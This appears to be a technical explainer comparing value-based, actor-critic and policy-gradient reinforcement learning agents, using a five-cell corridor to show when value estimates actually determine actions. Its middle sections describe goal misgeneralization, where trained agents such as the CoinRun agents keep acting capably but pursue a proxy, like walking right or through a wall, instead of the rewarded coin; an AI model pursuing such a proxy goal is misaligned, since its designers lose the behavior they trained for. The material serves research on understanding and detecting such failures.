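# When a value estimate drives a reinforcement learning agent's behavior: value-based, actor-critic and pure policy-gradient designs compared

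## Values, policies and three ways to build an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a board position or a frame of a video game, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state and a number called the reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move.

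Most agents of this sort also learn to estimate their future reward. Some compare these estimates at every step and take the action with the highest one. Others use them only during training, and some agents never produce any. A researcher who uses an agent's value estimates to predict its behavior may therefore be looking at the mechanism that picks the actions, or at a number the agent does not use to choose actions.

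### Returns and values

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 10, and the same reward one step later counts as 9. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it makes a short route to a reward worth more than a long one.

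The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and the action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. All three depend on the policy. A winning chess position, for example, has a low value for a player who will go on to blunder. The values under the best possible policy are called optimal, and the optimal V of a state is the largest optimal Q among its actions. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out that a task may have several optimal policies but only one set of optimal Q-values. An agent that has learned these Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

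An agent can compute values recursively, because the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to.

### A corridor with a coin

As an example, consider an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the coin in cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9.

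We can compute the optimal values by working backwards from the coin. From cell 4, one step right reaches the coin, so V(4) = 10. Cell 3 is one step further away, so V(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and likewise V(2) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Neither step from cell 3 earns an immediate reward, so each Q-value is the discounted value of the next cell, which gives Q(3,right) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Q(3,left) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Going left adds two moves to the path, so the coin's reward is discounted two more times. The optimal policy always goes right, so V(3) = Q(3,right), and the advantage of going left is 7.29 − 9 = −1.71.

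### Three families

A value-based agent learns the Q-values and derives its behavior from them. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The agent keeps an estimate for every action in every state and corrects it after each step, using the reward it received and the highest of its estimates for the next state. In cell 3 of the corridor, such an agent ends up with 9 for right and 7.29 for left, so it steps right. It stores no separate policy. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink in a suitable way and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown that the method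 may not converge correctly with other representations. Neural networks are one such representation, so the guarantee does not extend to agents built on them. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis call value-based methods critic-only and object that they never try to optimize the policy directly, and that a good approximation of the values does not reliably yield a near-optimal policy.

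Pure policy-gradient agents adjust the policy directly, without estimating values. Williams (1992) introduced the classic method, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* as a class of learning rules for neural networks whose outputs are partly random. When a reward arrives, the rule makes the outputs the network has just produced more or less likely, depending on how the reward compares with a reference level. Williams proved that the average weight change never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. A trained agent of this kind might go right in cell 3 with probability 0.99 without storing the values 9 or 7.29. Konda and Tsitsiklis name two drawbacks. The gradient estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and the agent does not accumulate what it learned earlier because it estimates a new gradient each time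 its policy changes.

Actor-critic agents combine an actor, which outputs actions, with a critic, which estimates values. The design goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson's *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (1983), which used two simple adaptive units to balance a pole on a moving cart. One unit chose the pushes, and the other learned to predict the outcome and supplied the first with its training signal. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a learning rule similar to the critic's fits the theory of dynamic programming, the backwards reasoning that produced the corridor's values. The design is attractive because the critic carries over what it learned from earlier experience, which steadies the actor's updates.

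Konda and Tsitsiklis observed that, in their setting, the actor's gradient depends on the Q-function only through its inner products with a small set of functions, which the form of the actor determines. The critic can therefore learn only a projection of the Q-function onto those functions. For example, a critic that added 5 to both Q-values in cell 3 would push the actor in the same average direction as a critic with the correct values. This matters for anyone who wants to interpret a critic, because it can be useful for training the actor even when its estimates of future reward are wrong.

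The policies of value-based agents "would not even exist without the action-value estimates", according to the textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods*. An agent with a parameterized policy can choose actions without using a value function, even if one helped to train it. In the corridor, the first agent has no way to act if its Q-table is deleted, but an actor-critic agent of the pole-balancing type still walks right without its critic.

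### When the coin moves

After training, the corridor changes. The coin is in cell 2, and cell 5 gives zero reward and does not end the episode. The agent starts in cell 3 and can see the whole corridor, including the coin.

One step left now reaches the coin, so Q(3,left) = 10. A step right leads to cell 4, two steps from the coin, where the best available return is 9. Q(3,right) is therefore 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so left is now the better action.

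| Cell | Left, training | Right, training | Left, test | Right, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 8.1 | coin | coin |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 5 | coin | coin | 8.1 | 7.29 |

A trained agent may well go right anyway. In every training episode the coin was at the right-hand end, so nothing in the agent's experience showed which of them earned the reward. The right-hand end is a proxy, a feature that coincides with the rewarded one in training but can separate from it later. This proxy is also easy to learn because an agent can go right while ignoring the coin.

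Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it in video games, including CoinRun, on which the corridor is loosely modeled. In their definition, an agent trains on a reward function R, the intended objective, and is deployed after some aspect of the environment has changed. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent collects little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function R′, which they call the behavioral objective.

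A misgeneralizing agent differs from one that fails in the ordinary way because it remains capable. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 has stopped functioning, while the agent that goes to cell 5 also collects nothing but can still navigate a corridor. The definition also excludes cases in which the designers wrote the wrong reward. In those cases the agent scores highly on the reward and the designers dislike the result, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on a reward function that may be exactly what its designers wanted.

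The word "appears" matters because an outside observer infers the behavioral objective from what the agent does. "Move right", "reach cell 5" and "touch the far wall" all predict the same path in the corridor. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might also explain their agents' behavior, but they only needed a plausible proxy to exist.

The inference can be made precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. Either the trajectory came from something pursuing a reward function, or it came from a "device", a policy with no goal behind it.

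P(τ, agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(τ, device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over possible devices d

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and the first quantity exceeds the second on average over its trajectories τ there. The same ingredients give each candidate objective R a probability proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

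Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a gridworld, a small board on which every accessible square could be the goal. One policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be. The negative log-probability of its trajectories, where lower means likelier, was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which gave a 0.9999 probability that the policy was an agent. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random once it was off it. Its figures were 72 and 69, and its probability of being an agent was about 0.07. The test sorted both cases correctly, but the board was small enough to enumerate every goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that in larger environments the sums soon become intractable and a prior over objectives is hard to choose. For the video games, they simply proposed a behavioral objective for each agent and checked whether its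 behavior fitted.

They also give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the change, and some proxy must track the intended objective during training but diverge from it afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they do not guarantee the failure. Whether it happens depends mostly on which features are easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

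### Three gaps

That definition refers only to the reward function and what the agent does, so it also applies to agents that have no value estimates. For agents that have them, three separate comparisons are possible, and they are easy to confuse. Below, "value readout" means any number a trained agent outputs that is meant to estimate future reward.

Value-goal divergence occurs when an agent does not take the action its readout scores highest. A Q-learning agent that kept its training table would go right from cell 3 in the changed corridor, and its readout would also favor going right, with a score of 9 against 7.29 for going left. Its behavior and readout agree, even though it is walking away from the coin.

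**Readout against actual return.** This comparison checks whether the readout matches the reward the agent goes on to collect. The same agent's readout at cell 3 is 9, but it collects 0 if it then stays at the right-hand end until time runs out. The true optimal value of a step right, 8.1, is also a poor forecast, because it assumes that the agent turns round afterwards. Readouts can be wrong in this way during training as well. Watkins and Dayan warn that early Q-values may not accurately reflect the policy they implicitly define. Such errors are sometimes harmless. If the readout were exactly double the correct value in every state of the original corridor, it would greatly overestimate the return, but the agent would still take the shortest route to the coin.

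**Behavior against intended goal.** Does the agent pursue what its designers rewarded? This is the comparison that goal misgeneralization concerns.

A readout can even disagree with an agent's behavior because it is accurate. Suppose an agent always goes right in the changed corridor, and its readout gives the exact Q-values of its own policy. From cell 3, going right is worth 0 because the agent will never turn back, while one step left is worth 10. Left therefore has the highest estimate, but the agent goes right. The agent would take the coin if the readout chose its actions, but if a separate actor chooses them, a perfect critic alongside it does not change the behavior. Langosco and colleagues draw the same conclusion from CoinRun, where their actor and critic had learned different proxies. They note that such differences could produce goal misgeneralization even when the critic has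 learned the true value function.

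## How to tell whether a value estimate drives behavior

Whether a readout drives behavior depends on how the deployed agent computes its actions, so we first write that computation down. The action depends on the current observation, the trained weights, any random numbers and any intermediate results, which may include the readout. We then replace the readout with another number, keep everything else fixed and compute the action again. The readout is constitutive if some replacement changes the action in some state, and a side predictor if no replacement does in any state. If the agent samples its actions, we compare the action probabilities instead.

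Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe a drastic test in which a random function replaces the value estimate after training. They argue that a trained actor-critic agent would be unaffected, while AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches possible moves before playing, would move almost at random. They offer this as an illustration and report no experiment. The actor-critic claim doesn't need one, because the formula for the agent's action does not include the critic, which is its value estimate.

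Replacing an estimate with a single new value may not change an agent's behavior, even when the agent chooses actions only by its estimates. In cell 3 of the corridor, the Q-learning agent has estimates of 9 for right and 7.29 for left. Adding 1 to the estimate for left gives 8.29, and the agent still goes right. The replacement has to close the gap of 1.71 to affect the agent's choice.

The weights also have to stay fixed, because changing a critic's estimates during training can change the weights and therefore the policy, even if the finished agent never uses the critic. The same can happen in an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

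Some designers publish the formula for the agent's action. *PAVE* (2026), a method for training robot policies, defines the deployed action as a function of the observation, three other inputs and the sampling noise. The time at which a recorded episode finished helps select the training targets but is not an input to the policy, so changing it after training cannot change an action.

### Three roles

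In the corridor, the three possible roles of a value estimate look like this:

| Role of the estimate | How the deployed agent acts | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Used when acting | Takes the action with the higher Q(s,a) | Some replacements change the action |
| Used only in training | Draws an action from π(a\|s) and ignores V(s) | No replacement changes the action |
| Not present | Draws an action from π(a\|s) | There is nothing to replace |

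The actor-critic and pure policy-gradient agents choose actions by the same formula. If their policies are the same, their behavior cannot show which one has a critic.

The type of readout doesn't show whether an estimate drives behavior either, because an agent can score individual actions without using the scores to choose between them. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes an agent whose policy network has an extra output that estimates the advantage of each action. The training procedure evaluates this output only when it updates the policy, so the output is a side predictor.

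The same critic can also be used either to train an actor or to choose actions directly. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates learning a critic from extracting a policy from it. A designer can train an actor with the critic and then leave the critic out of the deployed agent. Alternatively, the deployed agent can use the critic to score a handful of candidate actions each time it acts, and take the highest-scoring one. The critic's weights may be identical in both cases, but only the second agent uses them to choose actions.

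### Only differences between actions count

In cell 3 of the corridor, the argmax agent's action depends on which Q-value is larger. Adding 2 to Q(3,left) raises it to 9.29, above the 9 for right, so the agent turns left. Adding 2 to both Q-values gives 9.29 and 11, and the agent goes right as before. For an agent whose policy is a separate output, adding 2 to V(3) also leaves the action unchanged.

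The second result holds in general. Adding any number b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action to Q(s,a) leaves the highest-scoring action unchanged. The readout therefore depends only on the differences between action values in the same state, not on their overall level.

A well-known design makes the split visible. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that divides into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantages of the actions. A final layer combines them:

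Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A(s,·) over all actions)

For cell 3, the state-value stream could output 8.145 and the advantage stream 0.855 for right and −0.855 for left, giving Q-values of 9 and 7.29. Adding 2 to the state-value output raises the Q-values to 11 and 9.29, and the agent still goes right. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream alone is enough to choose actions. The state-value stream is therefore a side predictor, even though the agent acts on its Q-values. It still affects training, because the target for a step from cell 2 to cell 3 is 0.9 times the highest Q-value in cell 3, which includes the stream's output.

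The 8.145 differs from the true V(3), which is 9, because subtracting the average puts both streams off by a constant. Wang and colleagues accepted this offset in exchange for more stable training. Without any subtraction, the network could move any amount from one stream to the other and output the same Q-values.

The two streams can also respond to different things on the screen. In the driving game Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that the state-value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage stream was sensitive mainly when a car was directly ahead. The agent's choice of action depends on the advantage stream, so studying the state-value stream would not have shown what the agent steers by.

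State values do drive behavior when an agent looks ahead. Suppose an agent knows where each step leads and compares the values of the next cells. In cell 4, going right earns 10 and going left is worth 0.9 × V(3) = 8.1, so the agent goes right. Adding 3 to V(3) raises the value of going left to 10.8, so the agent goes left instead. V(3) affects the choice as part of an action value, as value estimates do in AlphaZero's search. An exception would be an agent programmed to give up whenever its estimate fell below some threshold, because the level of the estimate itself would affect what it did.

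### Room for divergence

An agent's room for divergence is the set of value functions its readout could output without changing its behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction for rewards, grouping reward functions that give the same result when some object, such as an optimal policy, is computed from them. We adapt this by grouping value readouts that give the same deployed policy.

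Leaving ties aside, an argmax agent behaves the same under every Q-function that ranks its chosen action first in each state. As *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, applying any strictly increasing function to the Q-values doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the order of the actions stays the same. Even the order of the lower-ranked actions can change without affecting behavior. If three actions score 9, 7 and 5, swapping the lower two scores doesn't change the agent's choice.

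A softmax agent turns its Q-values into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), summed over all actions b

The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers high-scoring actions. In cell 3 with β = 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.85. Adding 2 to Q(3,left) cuts this to 0.43. Adding 2 to both values leaves it at 0.85, because the top and bottom of the softmax fraction are both multiplied by exp(2), which cancels. Skalse and colleagues prove that a shift leaves softmax probabilities unchanged if and only if it is the same for every action in a state. The Q-functions that produce the same softmax policy are therefore exactly the original plus any state-dependent b(s). Doubling both original Q-values raises the softmax agent's probability of going right to 0.97, but would not change an argmax agent's choice.

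That set assumes a fixed β. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that an observer cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the softmax temperature (the inverse of β) using behavior alone. An observer who does not know β therefore cannot tell the doubled values from the original values at twice the β, which limits any attempt to recover values from a policy.

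For a policy with an unused critic, the set contains every value function there is.

| Agent | Compatible readouts | In cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax over Q | Any Q that ranks the chosen action first | Any pair with right above left, such as −50 and −1000 |
| Softmax over Q, β known | The original Q plus any b(s) | Any pair with right exactly 1.71 above left |
| Separate policy, unused critic | Every value function | Any number for V(3) |

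The argmax agent's set is large and includes readouts that predict reward very poorly. But every readout in it gives the highest score to the action the agent takes, so value-goal divergence cannot occur. For the softmax agent, every readout in the set gives the highest score to the most likely action, although the agent sometimes draws another. Only with the unused critic does the set include readouts that favor a different course of action.

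A shift by b(s) can correspond to a real difference in reward. Suppose we subtract 1.8 from the reward for entering cell 3 and add 2 to the reward for leaving it. Both Q-values in cell 3 rise by 2, since the agent collects the bonus whichever way it leaves. The Q-values elsewhere stay the same, because the penalty on entry cancels the discounted bonus that follows. This is potential shaping, a change to rewards long known to preserve optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it shifts Q and V equally within each state, leaving the advantages unchanged. An agent trained on either reward function could walk the same path, so its behavior would not show whether it was rewarded for leaving cell 3.

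### How training couples readout and behavior

An unused critic could output anything without affecting the agent, but a trained critic usually outputs something sensible. Coupling is the degree to which training pushes the value estimate and the agent's behavior to agree. It can be strong in some states and absent in others.

The policy also influences the critic. An on-policy critic learns to predict the current policy's returns, so its estimates depend on what the actor does. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from an actor trained to imitate an expert. Because the imitation is imperfect, the expert's returns may not match the actor's, so the method runs the imitating actor to collect new returns and trains the critic on those.

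The critic influences the actor through the advantage. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), which applies actor-critic learning to a problem in particle physics, estimates the advantage as the observed return minus the critic's value for the state. When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic's training loss sends no gradient to the actor, so the critic affects the actor only through this baseline. A baseline that is 2 too high cancels out on average, as an equal error in both Q-values does.

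The shift no longer cancels when the advantage also contains the critic's values for later states, as it does in many versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. In the one-step form, the advantage is r + γV(next state) − V(current state). With correct values in the corridor, moving left from cell 3 has an advantage of −1.71 and moving right has an advantage of 0. If the critic overestimates V(2) by 2, the advantage of moving left becomes 0.9 × 10.1 − 9 = 0.09, and training pushes the actor toward moving left. The same error would not affect the actor if it were introduced after training.

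Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in trained agents, a critic with its own network tended to bias the actor's updates in ways that made the critic's learning problem easier. This affected the data the agent collected. Some additions to the critic's training improved its predictions but could keep the policy from reaching the optimum.

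Many agents couple actor and critic more directly, by having both read from a shared trunk, a stack of layers that processes the observation before the network splits into two outputs. PPO then maximizes one combined objective:

L = L_policy − c₁L_value + c₂ × (entropy of the policy)

L_value is the critic's prediction error, and the entropy term rewards some randomness in the actions. The gradient of L_value passes through the trunk, so it changes features the actor also uses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, these features may end up good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

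The actor and critic learn different features when they have separate networks. Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents with shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of video games with procedurally generated levels. After separation, the actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. Information that could predict state values rose in both, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. Because the actor's features also contain information about value, a negative result in the intervention test means only that the agent does not act on this particular readout. The policy network may still contain information about value elsewhere.

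When an actor and critic share a trunk, overwriting the critic's output does not change the action probabilities, because the actor still receives the same features. The critic's value estimate is therefore not part of how the agent chooses actions. Editing the trunk may change both the value estimate and the behavior, but that does not mean one change caused the other.

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the actor and critic shared a trunk but learned different proxies. In training, the coin always lay beside a solid wall, and reaching the coin ended the episode. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor consistent with them should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. No training episode had continued past the wall, so nothing in training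 had pushed the actor and critic to be consistent there.

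## Agents that take the action with the highest Q-value

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value acts in line with its estimates almost by definition, and the few exceptions come from how it searches for the highest value. Such an agent could not have walked through the CoinRun wall while its estimates were higher for turning back. Its Q-values can still be poor forecasts of return, and even accurate ones may not reveal which reward the agent is pursuing.

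### Learning the Q-values

The correction that Q-learning makes after each step fits in one line. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves its old estimate part of the way toward a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′):

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)], with the maximum over all actions a′

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent starts in the original corridor with a table full of zeros and α = 0.5. The first time it steps right from cell 4, the target is 10 and Q(4,right) rises to 5. The next time it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and Q(3,right) rises to 2.25. With repetition, the coin's reward spreads back along the corridor until Q(4,right) settles at 10 and Q(3,right) at 9. Training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

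The target uses the highest Q-value in s′, whichever action the agent actually takes there. The agent can therefore learn the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, while following a different policy. It needs to explore because, if it always followed its early estimates, it might never try better actions. The usual solution is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise.

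A table of Q-values cannot cover a video game, which has far more possible screens than an agent will ever see. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes the last four frames of an Atari game, each reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and outputs a Q-value for every action in a single pass.

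After each action, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory that holds the latest million frames. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target and a loss for each:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻)

loss = (y − Q(s,a; θ))²

θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy, the target network, which stays fixed while θ changes. If the step ended the game, y is r. Gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce the loss. Drawing old steps at random breaks up a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the action with the highest Q-value is "left", the newest data come mostly from the left of the screen, and without random sampling the network would train on little else.

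During training, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of ten million frames. Using the same settings for every game, DQN beat all previous approaches on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The training procedure replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games. DQN's Q-values therefore estimate a discounted count of rewarding events rather than the game score, and the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

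### From Q-values to actions

A deployed DQN agent feeds the current screen through the network and takes the action with the highest output. It has no other component that could choose differently. Evaluations often keep a little randomness, and Mnih and colleagues used ε = 0.05. In the corridor, such an agent would go right from cell 3 with probability 0.975, because half of its random moves are also to the right. Only its random moves to the left differ from the action with the highest Q-value.

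An observer still has to read the Q-values the agent actually compares, because some agents compute more than one set. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), the agent trains two Q-functions and acts on their average. Suppose that in cell 3 one function gives 9 for right and 7.29 for left, and the other gives 6 for right and 8 for left. The averages are 7.5 for right and 7.645 for left, so the agent goes left even though the first function favors right. Reading the target network can also mislead an observer, since it outputs Q-values but normally has no part in choosing actions.

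An agent cannot compare every action when the actions are continuous. A robot arm can move by any distance in any direction, so the network cannot have an output for each movement. It can instead take a proposed action as an extra input and output its Q-value, and the agent then searches for the action with the highest value. In QT-Opt, a method that Google researchers developed for robotic grasping in 2018, the agent draws a batch of random actions, scores them with the Q-network, fits a bell curve to the best few and draws a new batch from that curve. After a few rounds it takes the best action found. The same kind of search finds the maximum in the training target, so the method needs no actor.

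In this design, the Q-values still determine the action, but the search can miss the maximum. Suppose the Q-value is 8.5 over a wide range of gentle movements and 9 in a narrow range of fast ones. If no sampled action falls in the narrow range, the agent makes a gentle movement even though some fast ones have a higher Q-value. Sampling more actions makes this less likely. Methods that train an actor to find the maximum replace the search with a second network, which can also have errors.

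### Why the forecasts run high

The maximum of several uncertain estimates is too high on average. Suppose a state has two actions, each worth exactly 9, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 10 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth, so it averages 9.5. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its target, and bootstrapping passes the extra 0.5, slightly discounted, to earlier states.

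Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all actions in a state are equally good and their estimated Q-values are correct on average but not all exact, the highest estimate is too high, whatever the source of the errors. For m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controller.

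Van Hasselt and colleagues ran trained DQN agents and compared their Q-values with the discounted rewards the agents went on to collect. DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested, but the effect on play varied widely. In Pong the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate, as one would expect if the error were about the same for every action. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates rose sharply while the scores fell. Mnih and colleagues had suggested the average predicted Q as a steadier measure of training progress than the noisy game score, but in these two games it would have risen as the agent got worse.

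Their remedy, Double DQN, separates choosing an action from scoring it. The current network picks the best action in the next state, and the target network supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a; θ)

Double DQN picks the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from an older copy. If the current network overrates an action by chance, the older copy may not share the error. Double DQN raised the median score over 49 Atari games from DQN's 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The correction is only partial, however, because the two networks are still similar. When Nagarajan and colleagues measured Double DQN on 57 Atari games, it overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where both DQN and Double DQN had scored zero in the 2015 tests.

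An agent's Q-values can become more accurate on average but less useful for comparing actions, so better estimates do not always lead to better play. Nagarajan and colleagues' method trains each of its two Q-functions on targets that the other one evaluates. When the Q-functions shared hidden layers, the method reduced overestimation relative to Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored 31% higher overall. Two completely separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but scored only 23% higher than Double DQN. Also giving each network its own stored experience reduced overestimation again but made performance much worse.

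*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of inflation that affects comparisons between actions. Successive screens look alike, so when a reward raises an action's value on one screen, it also tends to raise that action's value on the next. The maximum then tends to land on that action, and the raised value feeds back into the target. If the agent replayed a single rewarded step repeatedly, the estimate could climb to r/(1 − γ). A reward of 10 with γ = 0.9 could produce an estimate of 100, even if no further reward followed. In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues found a consistently high rate of matches between the action just taken and the top action on the next screen. This supports the first half of the loop, but the limit of r/(1 − γ) comes from an idealized calculation.

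### Forecasts that no policy could fulfill

A Q-value can also forecast a return that the agent could never collect with any setting of its weights, an error known as delusional bias. Suppose an agent meets two junctions in a row and must turn right at the first and left at the second to reach a prize worth 10. Its network is so simple that its weights always rank the same turn highest at both junctions. The target for turning right at the first junction is 0.9 × 10 = 9, since the best turn at the second is left. But any weights that make the agent turn right at the first junction also make it turn right at the second and miss the prize, so the network cannot represent the policy that the 9 is based on.

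*ConQUR* (2020), a method for reducing delusional bias, illustrates it with a small example from Lu and colleagues (2018). The best policy the approximator can represent is worth 0.5, but Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration settles on one worth only 0.3. The approximator shares weights across states, so weights that give an action a high value in one state also give it a high value in another, and Q-learning ends in a compromise. The Q-values would still predict every action this agent takes, but they would not show that the approximator can represent a better policy, because Q-learning never evaluates any representable policy as a whole.

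### Small gaps and sudden changes

The difference between the best and the second-best Q-value in a state is the action gap. When it is small, a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the agent's choice. Chen and colleagues write the probability of a wrong choice between two actions as

P(wrong choice) = P(error of the worse action − error of the better action > action gap)

In cell 3 of the original corridor, the Q-values of right and left differ by 1.71. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the agent ranks left above right with probability 0.11. Agents for Atari usually discount much less, with γ = 0.99. The Q-values in cell 3 would then be 9.90 and 9.70, and the probability would rise to 0.44. When γ is close to 1, a step in the wrong direction reduces the return only slightly, so the correct values are close together and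 noise can easily reverse their order.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the action with the highest Q-value. They used states from the agent's memory to compare the network with a copy from one update earlier. In Double DQN on 15 Atari games, the top action changed in about 9% of states per update. When they informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, the top action in an average state would change about a million times over a full training run. In Pong, the rate was still about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that the changes also accumulate over successive updates. In Double DQN agents on MinAtar, a set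 of simplified Atari games, the share of altered top actions rose above 20%.

Schaul and colleagues tried to isolate the cause of churn. It continued when they fixed the training data, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had actually received. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function. A method that widens action gaps also reduced churn, which fits the formula above. Buttons that do the same thing in a game did not explain it.

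Churn also shows how directly Q-values control behavior. Some agents learned well with ε = 0 because their top actions changed so often that they kept trying new things. When the agent also chose its actions using the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Because of churn, a set of Q-values describes only one version of the agent. After one more update, the agent may act differently in a tenth of its states, even though its Q-values have hardly changed.

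### After the coin moves

A Q-learning agent whose estimates depend only on its position still goes right from cell 3 after the coin has moved to cell 2. Its value of 9 for that move explains the choice but is now a wrong forecast. Cell 5 has no learned values because reaching it ended every training episode. If its Q-values are still zero, the agent breaks the tie at random and eventually steps back to cell 4. There, the value is 10 for right and 8.1 for left, so the agent returns to cell 5, by the wall. It never gets back to cell 3, so it never reaches the coin.

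If the agent kept learning, it would correct the error. With α = 0.5, the first unrewarded step into cell 5 would cut Q(4,right) from 10 to 5. The agent would then turn left in cell 4 and move back and forth between cells 3 and 4, while Q(3,right) fell to 8.15, then 7.54, then 7.04. Because 7.04 is below the 7.29 for left, the agent would turn left on its next visit to cell 3 and take the coin.

### Why one Q-value does not name the goal

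We can predict the agent's move from Q(3,right) = 9, but we can't identify the reward behind it, because a Q-value is a discounted sum of future rewards and different rewards can give the same sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value is 9 for a reward of 10 two steps away, a reward of 9 on the next step, or a reward of 0.9 on every step forever, since 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

In the submarine game Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues found that the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it and fell back once the enemy was gone. This pattern fits an agent that has learned to expect points from destroying enemies, but it would look much the same if the network responded to torpedoes in flight or to any other feature that reliably comes just before the points.

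Comparing Q-values in neighboring states can recover the reward on each step. If the Q-values are consistent with one another, we can rearrange the learning target:

r = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

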